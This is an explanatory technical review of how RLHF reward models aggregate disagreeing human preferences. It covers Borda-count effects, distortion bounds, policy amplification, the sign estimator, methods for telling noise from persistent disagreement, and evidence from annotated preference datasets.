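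Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theorem on artificial data, with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's value equals its number. At 0.8 and above, its value is either zero or twice its number, depending on a coin toss that the model's input leaves out. Average value therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the Borda count drops from about 90% to about 45% at 0.8, because half the time almost any other response is better. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

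### When the ranking matches average utility

Economists call the value a person places on an option its utility. A common standard for a shared reward model is average utility across people. If annotators could report utilities as numbers, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover the average, but comparisons record only which response an annotator prefers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training still ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. The distribution must also meet a mild condition, which the normal distribution does. Raising a response's average utility then makes it more likely to be preferred over each alternative, which raises its Borda count.

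These conditions suit momentary noise much better than persistent disagreement. If a population consists of two groups with fixed preferences, a person's deviation on one disputed response reveals their deviation on the next. The deviations are then not independent, so the theorem does not guarantee that the two rankings agree, although they still may.

In the student-aid example, suppose that seeing information about the Pell Grant lowers the utility of each high-income user (80% of the total) by 1 and raises that of each low-income user by 10. The average effect is $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2$, so the information does more good than harm. But a response that includes it wins only 20% of comparisons, and training scores it 1.39 points lower than the alternative. The gap would be the same if the gain for low-income users were 1,000 instead of 10.

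When users' choices are noisy, comparisons partly reflect how strongly users feel. If each user chose according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, high-income users would pick the grant response 27% of the time, because they dislike it only slightly, and low-income users would pick it almost always. It would still lose overall, winning 41.5% of comparisons. Anonymous comparisons cannot in general reveal average utility, so Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that outputs a range of scores for each response and can at least flag the disagreement.

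*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss in average utility by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. As Halpern and colleagues report the paper's result, the distortion of always choosing the Borda winner grows at least in proportion to how sharply people's choices track their utilities, and at most with the square of that sharpness. For any method that uses one anonymous comparison per person, distortion grows at least half as fast as the lower limit for Borda.

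In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues respond to a harsher finding by Gölz and colleagues, that the distortion of full RLHF can grow exponentially. Oko and Ulichney's group analyse a version of RLHF that caps the scores, and focus on the mismatch between the responses in the training data and those the starting policy produces. In their subtitle, they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Both papers concern worst cases, so neither shows how much average utility real annotators lose.

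### How the other responses change the ranking

A response's Borda count is an average over the responses it is compared with, so it depends on which responses those are. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of user and three responses.

| | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

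Each user's preferences follow a separate Bradley-Terry model, and responses 1 and 2 appear equally often in the data. When response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, the trained reward model ranks response 2 above response 1. At 4%, the ranking reverses, although no user's preferences have changed.

The win rates explain the flip. Response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2% of their comparisons, so it comes out ahead when the two mostly face each other. But against response 3, response 1 wins 57.5% of the time and response 2 only 52.0%. Type B users prefer response 2 to response 3 by five points, which already makes them choose it 99% of the time, so a stronger preference could barely raise its win rate. Each appearance of response 3 therefore helps response 1 more than response 2, and response 1 moves ahead once response 3's share passes about 3.7%.

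Shirali and colleagues chose numbers that leave the first two responses almost tied, and most real rankings should be more stable. But the ranking would still depend on the developer's choice of alternatives even with unlimited comparisons, because that choice is part of what defines the Borda count. The amount of noise in people's choices also affects the ranking. With all three responses sampled equally, training ranks response 1 above response 2, but making every user's choices noisier (a temperature of 2 instead of 1) reverses that order.

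They also estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party from a real survey, in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Of the four possible answers, the Borda count ranked the third first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Average utility favoured the fourth, "not at all likely". A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the Borda count's winner. The utilities come from a statistical model of the survey answers, so the result shows that realistic splits of opinion can produce the effect, but not how often it occurs in preference datasets.

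Uneven sampling is likely because developers usually generate candidate responses with a language model, which may produce many paraphrases of one answer and only one version of another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to such near-duplicates, so adding paraphrases can change the scores of unrelated responses. One remedy is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but it works only as well as the measure of closeness the developer chooses.

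### Compromise or mediocrity

Halpern and colleagues set out the case for the Borda count as a compromise rule. It rewards broad acceptability and penalizes divisive responses, even those that a narrow majority supports. In the example with responses A, B and C, nobody ranks B last, but 40% of people rank A last. Someone choosing one answer for everybody might reasonably pick B.

Another argument for the rule is that it gives everyone equal influence, regardless of how strong their preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is the average of its percentile rank across people. Someone who likes a response better than 90% of the alternatives contributes 0.9 to that average, however much better they like it. Ignoring the strength of preferences is what hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the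 most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

Critics reply that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally common types of user compare summaries of different lengths. Type A values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Type B reverses the values for long and short. Type C values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium, but the Borda count ranks medium first. If users always pick the summary they value more, medium wins two-thirds of its comparisons with each of the others. If each user's choices instead follow a Bradley-Terry model based on their own values, it wins 50.3%.

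Whether this is a failure depends on the aim. The medium summary gives every user something, while a long one gives a third of users a great deal and the rest nothing. Shirali and colleagues defend average utility partly by arguing that comparisons reveal differences in utility but not each person's zero point. Adding 10 to all of type A's utilities would leave their choices unchanged but could change who counts as worst off.

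The compromise defence is weakest when there are few alternatives. Percentile rank can stand in for strength of feeling only if other responses fall between the two being compared. With only two options, as in the student-aid example, the Borda count reduces to a majority vote, and the response that the low-income students badly need loses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists dissatisfied majorities and erased minorities among the failures to expect from RLHF. Ranking B over A leaves a majority dissatisfied, while the student-aid example shows a minority being erased.

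Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences in a Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive. In the A, B and C example, the 60% who like A best also prefer B to C. Suppose some of them falsely report that they prefer C to B. This lowers B's win rate without affecting A's, and if slightly more than a sixth of them do it, A moves into first place. The annotators would need to know roughly how others will vote. Paid contractors seldom know this, but an organised group rating responses on a public website might.

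### From a split vote to a one-sided policy

The reward model's ranking is only part of the story, because policy training also acts on the size of the score differences. That is how a 60–40 split among annotators became a 98–2 split in the policy's responses in the earlier example. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the general formula for two responses. If a share $p$ of people prefer response $y$, the best policy satisfies

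$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

The penalty weight $\beta$ typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the population's split to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows the result for a policy that starts with an even split.

| Share preferring the response | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | nearly 100% |
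| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |

In the student-aid example, a policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would include the grant information in about one in a million responses. A policy trained on average utilities with the same penalty would almost always include it. Neither would reproduce the 80–20 split, so the step that removes variety is separate from the step that decides which side's preference the policy follows.

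A smaller lead has less effect on the policy. In the summary example with Bradley-Terry users, the medium summary leads by only 0.013 points. The policy would write medium summaries just 36% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 64% of the time at $\beta = 0.01$. Training on average utilities would reduce the 36% at $\beta = 0.1$ to about 2%.

The starting policy can also outweigh people's preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer a response that the starting policy produces only 1% of the time. The best policy then produces it 37% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.5% of the time at $\beta = 1$. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where a very lopsided starting policy makes the trained policy disregard one side's preferences altogether. The paper reports preference collapse in experiments with two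 language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

Amplification helps when disagreement is mostly error. If 60% of annotators pick the correct answer and 40% make a mistake, a policy that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is more accurate than its data, much as a majority vote would be. Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, in which raters disagree 37% of the time and much of the variation may be random. The formula does not distinguish error from persistent disagreement, because both enter it as the same number $p$.

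Their method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty into a term that keeps the policy close to its starting version and a term that preserves variety. Setting the variety term to 1 makes the policy reproduce the population's split, adjusted for the starting policy. In practice, they got the best results from an intermediate setting, because text quality declined as variety increased. The method changes how often each side's preferred response appears, but not how the reward model ranks the responses.

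### The sign estimator

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) change the ranking itself by replacing the training loss. They show that standard training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences if each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and feature differences are normally distributed. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so confident people count less. A person who chooses 50–50 has a variance of 0.25, while one who chooses the same way 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01.

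The most confident people still influence the reward model, so Aouad and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that these people have no influence at all. As preferences get stronger, their weight falls in inverse proportion to their strength, so weight times strength levels off at a fixed maximum instead of falling to zero. This fits the student-aid example, where a gain of 1,000 counts no more than a gain of 10, but the low-income users still have their 20% of the vote.

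The sign estimator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sign}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[s \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\Big]$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if the annotator chose $y_1$ and $-1$ if they chose $y_2$. The loss depends only on whether the model ranks each pair as the annotator did. The size of the score difference no longer matters, so a model flexible enough to do so will side with the majority on each pair, as long as those majorities form a consistent ranking.

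Siding with the majority ranks responses by average utility under one further assumption, symmetry, which means that every pattern of deviations from the average utilities is as common as its mirror image. Two responses with the same average utility then tie in a vote. Raising the average of either one gives it a majority, so the majority always prefers the response with the higher average.

Two groups of equal size always meet this condition because their deviations are equal and opposite, but an 80–20 split does not. The sign estimator gives mixed results on the examples above.

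| Example | Highest average utility | Standard training ranks first | Sign estimator ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student aid | Grant information | Other content | Other content |
| Responses A, B and C | A | B | A |
| Two equal types | Response 2 | Response 1 or 2, depending on sampling | Response 2 |
| Summary length | Short and long (tied) | Medium | Medium |

In Shirali and colleagues' example, the method puts A ahead of B regardless of which alternatives are sampled, but it does nothing for the low-income students. Its loss is in effect the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so minimising it maximises the same average accuracy that can hide a badly served minority. Some developers get a similar effect by keeping only the majority label for each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses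 by how many pairwise majority votes they win.

To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues built 200 simulated annotators from the survey answers of real Americans. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a summary of each person's answers, estimated how likely that person would be to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a utility function to each simulated person, averaged the functions, and compared the preferences learned by each training method with this average. The angle between the two (0° is a perfect match, 90° is unrelated) fell from 63° with standard training to 41° with the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked differently from the average fell from 12% to 8%. The simulated annotators did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, and making them disagree more widened the sign estimator's advantage.

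The estimator also beat a method that used annotators' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups, each with its own reward model. Using two groups improved on standard training, but the results got worse with three or five, perhaps because each group had too little data. The ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback and reports that the estimator made more accurate predictions than standard training there too.

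A single language model produced all the simulated preferences, and they differed by only about 10 percentage points between two randomly chosen people. Real annotator groups with opposed preferences would be a harder test. Training is also harder because the sign function is flat except for a jump at zero, which gives no useful gradient, and finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general. Aouad and colleagues instead use a smooth approximation that they sharpen as training proceeds. In their guarantee for the exact method, the error bound shrinks as the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

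## What anonymous comparisons can and cannot reveal

When labelers split 60–40 on a comparison, a reward model learns the same scores whether the 40% made a mistake or want something different, although a developer should treat the two cases differently. Anonymous labels usually can't show which case applies. Recording which labels came from the same person makes it much easier to tell.

### Three explanations for an even split

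Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare the same two responses once, and 500 choose each one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that would produce this result. In the first, everyone is alike but noisy, so each person has a 50% chance of picking either response and might pick the other one tomorrow. In the second, half the people always prefer one response and half always prefer the other. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the form requires an answer, so people choose at random.

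Three quantities tell these populations apart. For each person, let $m$ be the probability that they prefer the first response minus the probability that they prefer the second, and let $a$ be the probability that they have no preference. Across people,

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The first, $\mu$, is the population's overall lean towards the first response, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second, $\tau$, measures persistent disagreement, from 0 when everyone has the same tendency to 1 when two equal groups always choose opposite responses. The third, $\alpha$, is the average chance of having no preference. All three populations have $\mu = 0$, but $\tau$ is 1 only for the two opposed groups and $\alpha$ is 1 only for the people with no preference.

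If people without a preference toss a fair coin, the share choosing the first response is $(1+\mu)/2$. Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in this formula, so anonymous labels on a pair reveal only $\mu$. Saravanan and colleagues prove that $\alpha$ could still be anything from zero to $1-|\mu|$. Once $\alpha$ is fixed, $\tau$ could be anything from zero to $1-\mu^2-\alpha$.

In the student-aid example, 80% of users choose other content over the grant information, so $\mu = 0.6$ in favour of other content. This split could come from two groups with fixed preferences ($\tau = 0.64$), from identical people who each choose the other content 80% of the time ($\tau = 0$), or from a population in which 60% always choose it and 40% don't care ($\alpha = 0.4$, $\tau = 0.24$). Only a unanimous vote removes the ambiguity. Collecting more anonymous labels doesn't help, because two populations with the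 same $\mu$ produce the same data at any sample size.

It is generous to assume that annotators with no preference choose by coin toss. Suppose 40% of annotators have no preference and always pick the longer response, while those with a preference split evenly between the two. The longer response then gets 70% of the votes. If we don't know how indifferent annotators choose, even $\mu$ is uncertain.

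### Asking the same person twice

Having some annotators label the same pair twice can help show whether persistent disagreement comes from noise or from fixed preferences, because noisy annotators will often contradict themselves and those with fixed preferences won't.

To see how much this reveals, write each label as +1 or −1. The product of two labels is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so the probability that they differ is half of one minus the average product. Labels from two different annotators are independent, which makes their average product $\mu^2$. When one person labels twice, each label has mean $m$, so the average product across people is $\mathbb{E}[m^2] = \mu^2 + \tau$. Therefore

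$$D_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the rate at which different annotators disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the rate at which annotators disagree with themselves.

If two equal groups have fixed, opposite preferences, two random annotators disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves. The gap between these two rates is 0.5, and $\tau$ is twice the gap, so $\tau = 1$. If each group instead picks its preferred response only 80% of the time, two random annotators still disagree half the time, but people now contradict themselves 32% of the time. The gap falls to 0.18, which gives $\tau = 0.36$, and the rest of the disagreement is noise.

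The derivation assumes that a person's second label depends on their stable tendency and not on their first label. This assumption could fail if people remember their first answers. If people who chose at random all repeated those answers, their labels would look exactly like those of two opposed groups. Leaving a long gap between the two labels should help. Saravanan and colleagues also point out that persistent disagreement needn't reflect different values, since people may consistently read the task in different ways.

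Near an even split, estimating $\tau$ on a single pair to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 400 annotators, each labeling the pair twice. Estimating an average over many pairs takes far fewer labels per pair, because the identity holds for averages too. A developer could take 5,000 pairs, have two people label each one, and ask one of them to label it again. The average gap would then have a standard error of about one percentage point. A low average could still hide a few sharply divided topics, so it would be worth calculating the gap for each topic separately.

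### Letting people abstain

Repeat labels can't distinguish noisy people from people with no preference, because both contradict themselves half the time. An "abstain" option can distinguish them if people use it whenever they have no preference, in which case the share who abstain equals $\alpha$. But the option alone can't distinguish noisy people from opposed groups.

| Population | Different annotators disagree | Same annotator disagrees | Abstain if allowed |
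|---|---|---|---|
| Identical but noisy | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal opposed groups | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first two columns describe forced choices. A single abstain button also combines different reasons for abstaining, such as finding the responses equally good or impossible to compare. A button for each reason would record them separately.

Saravanan and colleagues checked their results on 360 synthetic comparisons, divided equally into three classes. One class had little persistent disagreement and few people without a preference, one had high persistent disagreement, and one had many people without a preference. The right treatment was to average out the noise in the first class, personalise the responses in the second and ask for better feedback in the third. Every class had the same set of $\mu$ values, so a rule based only on anonymous labels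 chose the right treatment a third of the time, no better than chance. Repeat labels identified the comparisons that called for personalisation, and abstentions identified those that called for better feedback. Only the two together reliably identified all three classes.

The test involved no human annotators and no reward model. The artificial people followed the theory's assumptions exactly, so the result confirms the mathematics but does not show that real annotators would behave this way.

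### How much people's utilities vary

Shirali and colleagues give a short proof that anonymous comparisons can't, in general, reveal average utility. If we multiply everyone's utilities in any population by 100 and add enough completely indifferent people to make the original population 1% of the total, average utilities stay the same, but no response can win more than 50.5% of its comparisons with another. A larger multiplier, with proportionally more indifferent people, brings the votes arbitrarily close to coin tosses, whichever response has the higher average utility. Therefore, no fixed number of comparisons can guarantee a ranking better than chance.

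They also prove that standard methods can't estimate the variance of people's utilities. The table shows two populations based on a construction from one of their proofs. In each population, two groups of equal size compare a response with an alternative. A group's utility lead is how much more it values the response than the alternative.

| | Group 1 chooses it | Group 2 chooses it | Overall | Average utility lead | Variance of the lead |
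|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar groups | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Different groups | 96.7% | 36.7% | 66.7% | 1.41 | 3.8 |

The proof covers M-estimators, which choose the estimate that minimises a sum with one term for each data point. Average-loss training and maximum likelihood both work this way. Because each term contains a single anonymous label, the sum depends on people's preferences only through the average choice rates. The two populations have the same average choice rates, so an M-estimator estimates the same variance for both and must be wrong about at least one.

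Two labels from each person can distinguish the two cases. If everyone judged this comparison twice, both labels would favour the response 44.4% of the time with similar groups and 53.4% of the time with different groups. Subtracting the square of the overall rate (44.4%) gives the variance of people's choice probabilities, which is 0 with similar groups and 0.09 with different groups. This variance is a quarter of Saravanan and colleagues' $\tau$.

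Shirali and colleagues convert this figure into a variance of utilities, $V$, and use it to correct the formula for the overall choice rate:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average utility lead of $y_1$ and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard DPO uses only the first term, which treats everyone as having the average utilities. For the different groups, that term predicts that 80% of people will choose $y_1$. The corrected formula predicts 62%, which is closer to the true 66.7%. Shirali and colleagues call this a first-order correction because it adds one term to the approximation.

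The two labels from one person don't have to be for the same pair. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how one person will answer two different comparisons, then give it the same comparison twice. Ordinary annotator identifiers are therefore enough if the model is also accurate on repeated comparisons, which it never saw in training. In a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of user, standard DPO favoured compromise responses, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average utility. They didn't test the correction on a language model.

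If every type of user labels every pair, a developer can recover the average lead exactly by training only on the pairs where all types agree. In the example of different groups, both groups choose the response in 35.4% of cases and both reject it in 2.1%, a ratio of 16.8. Dividing the logarithm of 16.8 by two, the number of groups, gives the correct average lead of 1.41. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and recovers the best policy must ignore the pairs on which types disagree. They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts relabelled by three simulated types of user who cared only about length. The reward model's agreement with average utility rose from 89.6% to 93.9%.

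### Patterns across many comparisons

Saravanan and colleagues' result assumes nothing about how a person's preferences on one prompt relate to their preferences on another. Real preferences are more regular than that. For example, someone who likes concise answers probably likes them on many topics. Shirali and colleagues suggest that additional assumptions may make it possible to identify types of annotator from anonymous data.

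In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the win rates of A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.216, while those for the opposite cycle multiply to 0.024. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the two products must be equal. The annotators therefore can't all follow the same Bradley-Terry model, and a developer could discover this without knowing who gave any label. But annotators who all shared a different rule for choosing could produce the same percentages, so the evidence for groups depends on how well the Bradley-Terry model describes individual choices.

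Even that assumption is not always enough. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model in which utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as relevance and style. People differ only in their weights. Suppose half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has weights $-\beta$. If the first group chooses a response with probability $p$, the second chooses it with probability $1-p$, so the overall rate is 50% for every prompt and every pair of responses. Even with infinitely many people, one comparison from each would not distinguish this population from people choosing at random.

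Opposite preferences also cancel when the groups differ in size. If 60% of people have weights $\beta$ and 40% have the opposite weights, the smaller group cancels out two-thirds of the larger one. The comparisons look the same as those from a population in which 20% have weights $\beta$ and 80% choose at random. A large minority with opposite preferences can therefore be mistaken for indifference, however many prompts the dataset contains.

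### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues show that asking each person to pick a favourite from three responses can solve this problem. For example, suppose one group values long, medium and short summaries at 2, 0 and −2, and an equally large group has the opposite values. Extending the Bradley-Terry model to three options gives these choices:

| Summary | Group that likes long | Group that likes short | Both groups together | Indifferent people |
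|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 86.7% | 1.6% | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Medium | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 33.3% |
| Short | 1.6% | 86.7% | 44.1% | 33.3% |

In two-way comparisons, the two groups' combined results would be 50% for every pair, the same as for indifferent people. With three options, the two groups would rarely choose the medium summary, which distinguishes them from indifferent people. Identical people who all disliked medium summaries would also rarely choose them, but in two-way comparisons they would prefer a long summary to a medium one 79% of the time, rather than 50%.

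The general result is a 2012 econometrics theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues apply to preference data. It shows that choices among three or more options determine the full distribution of weights in the population, given unlimited data and several conditions. Utility must be a weighted sum of known features, and choices must follow the extended Bradley-Terry model. Extreme weights must be rare enough that the distribution's mean, variance and higher moments determine it, which is true of most common distributions. The features of the responses must vary freely in every direction around zero. Finally, people's weights must be independent of the prompts and responses they see.

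The last condition can fail when people write their own prompts, as with the medical experts in the first section. The requirement that features be known is also hard to meet, because a reward model normally learns its features from text. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open whether the result extends beyond weighted sums.

Two-way comparisons can also identify a person's weights if that person makes enough of them. The comparisons must differ in at least as many independent ways as there are features, so five features need at least five comparisons, and a realistic reward model might need thousands. Developers can try to find a few distinct groups with mixture models, which may take far fewer comparisons from each person.

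Chidambaram and colleagues also ran a simulation with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, in which each simulated person made one choice. They used a method that sorts people into groups and trains a policy for each group. When people chose between two options, accuracy for the two opposite personalities was 51.5% and 55.0%, and with three options it was 58.4% for both. Training with the true group labels gave 76.0% and 77.3%, so the third option closed only a small part of the gap. Some of the gain may come simply from the extra information in a three-way choice.

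### What a dataset should record

These results give developers a fairly specific list of data to collect. Most labels can remain ordinary two-way comparisons, and developers can collect the more expensive kinds for a sample.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| A code identifying the annotator on every label | Which preferences go together in the same person, and how much people differ |
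| Labels from several annotators on the same pair | How often different people disagree |
| Repeat labels from the same annotator, well spaced | How much of the disagreement is persistent |
| Abstentions, with separate options for a tie and for responses that are hard to compare | How many people have no preference, and why |
| Some choices among three responses | Whether opposite preferences are cancelling out |
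| The instructions and source of each comparison | Whether people disagreed because they had different tasks |
| How annotators came to see each prompt | Whether differences between people are mixed up with differences between prompts |

The annotator code is the obvious place to start, because a company that pays its annotators already knows who gave each label and can publish a random code in place of each name. The code is most informative when annotators judge some prompts assigned at random. If they judge only prompts they wrote themselves, even a complete set of codes may not show whether a difference comes from the person or the prompt.

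## What records of real annotators show

Annotators often disagree, and some of their disagreement comes from stable differences between them. The best-documented differences are matters of taste, such as how long an answer should be. Demographic groups also differ on average, but demographics have so far done little to help researchers predict which response an annotator will choose.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

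Unlike many preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment include an ID for every annotator. The table compares them with Anthropic's HH-RLHF. One comparison in the table is one set of responses that a person judged.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
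| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Labels linked to annotators | No | Yes | Yes |

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They matched samples of about 300 people each in the US and the UK to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants completed a survey and then held about six conversations with AI models, split between any topic they liked, their own values and controversial subjects. They wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses at a time on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100.

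When US participants saw the most popular model next to three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time, against 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people pick one model for the whole US sample. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white people picked models that suited the sample as a whole better but non-white participants worse. The first section's example of two reward models shows the same pattern, with a higher average and a worse result for a minority.

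*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Meta team behind Community Alignment hired annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling company. Community Alignment's shared prompts let researchers compare several people's choices among the same responses, which PRISM does not allow.

The paper's main evidence on disagreement comes from a separate, nationally representative survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. For each of 20 everyday prompts, people chose among four responses, some written to express religious and traditional values, some to express secular ones, and some to favour security over self-expression. In every country, the distribution of people's average choices had a single peak near the balanced response, with many people on either side, rather than splitting into two separate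 groups.

Some of that spread is probably noise. If the prompts were evenly divided, each person saw about seven on each dimension. Had everyone chosen at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses (scored 0, 0.5 and 1), their averages would still have formed a peak at 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the spread alone doesn't show how many people have stable preferences for one side.

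Zhang and colleagues also put the survey questions to 21 language models, which heavily favoured secular and self-expressive answers. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four responses from one model contained no traditional response, or none that stressed security. If no response offers religious comfort, a bereaved user who wants it and one who doesn't can't show that difference through their choices. Low disagreement in an ordinary preference dataset can therefore mean that annotators never saw the responses that would divide them, which leaves a reward model trained on it with little evidence of what either group wants.

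### Why annotators split

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several labels for each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five each. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone gave a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

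Agreement between annotators was low in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Users of the published data could not have seen this disagreement, because both datasets had been published with only combined labels, and HelpSteer2 had also left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

The team read samples of the split pairs and noted likely causes. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

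| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
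| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes concern style. Annotators' values matter mainly when they judge refusals, which were common only in MultiPref, where some prompts come from a dataset of harmful requests. Ambiguous prompts need a different remedy. If a user asks a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one annotator may expect a first-person description and another a working command line. The assistant could ask which the user meant, without knowing anything else about them.

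Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their evidence makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. They inferred the causes from the text, and many pairs differ in length in a way that could explain a split, whether or not length influenced anyone. The samples were also small, with 100 pairs from each dataset used to develop the categories and 50 more to check them.

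The rate of splits is also a poor guide to why annotators disagree. If we ignore ties, four annotators with identical preferences who each make a mistake 12% of the time would split on 40% of pairs, which is about the rate in MultiPref.

The reward models that the team trained and tested did not detect these splits. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, 1.22 when they disagreed, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most considered the pair tied. Using a small gap to predict disagreement gave an AUC between 0.40 and 0.49 across the conventional models, slightly worse than guessing.

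Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice did not fix this. A model that predicts both an average score and a spread for each response did better, with an AUC of 0.62 on MultiPref and no loss of accuracy. An earlier version by Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 0.55, and its accuracy in predicting preferences fell to 53%, against 66% for the newer one. Disagreement can therefore be predicted from the text, but not very well.

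### How often people disagree with themselves

Fewer studies measure how often annotators agree with themselves. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest for AI responses. It brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later. Each participant talked to four models at once, then rated and ranked the four conversations in the same sitting. The highest-rated conversation was also ranked first 68.8% of the time. Some of the mismatches probably occurred because participants had almost no preference between two conversations, since two of the four models had been trained on much the same data.

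Participants' general views looked far more stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences. This test is easier to pass than judging the same responses again, because people may readily endorse any sensible statement they know is their own.

Annotators can also be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for form, where 1 is perfect agreement. But when annotators rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, every new rating was within one point of the first. Two random ratings would be that close only about half the time.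 The task was not about preferences, but it shows how low agreement between people can come from stable differences in how they judge.

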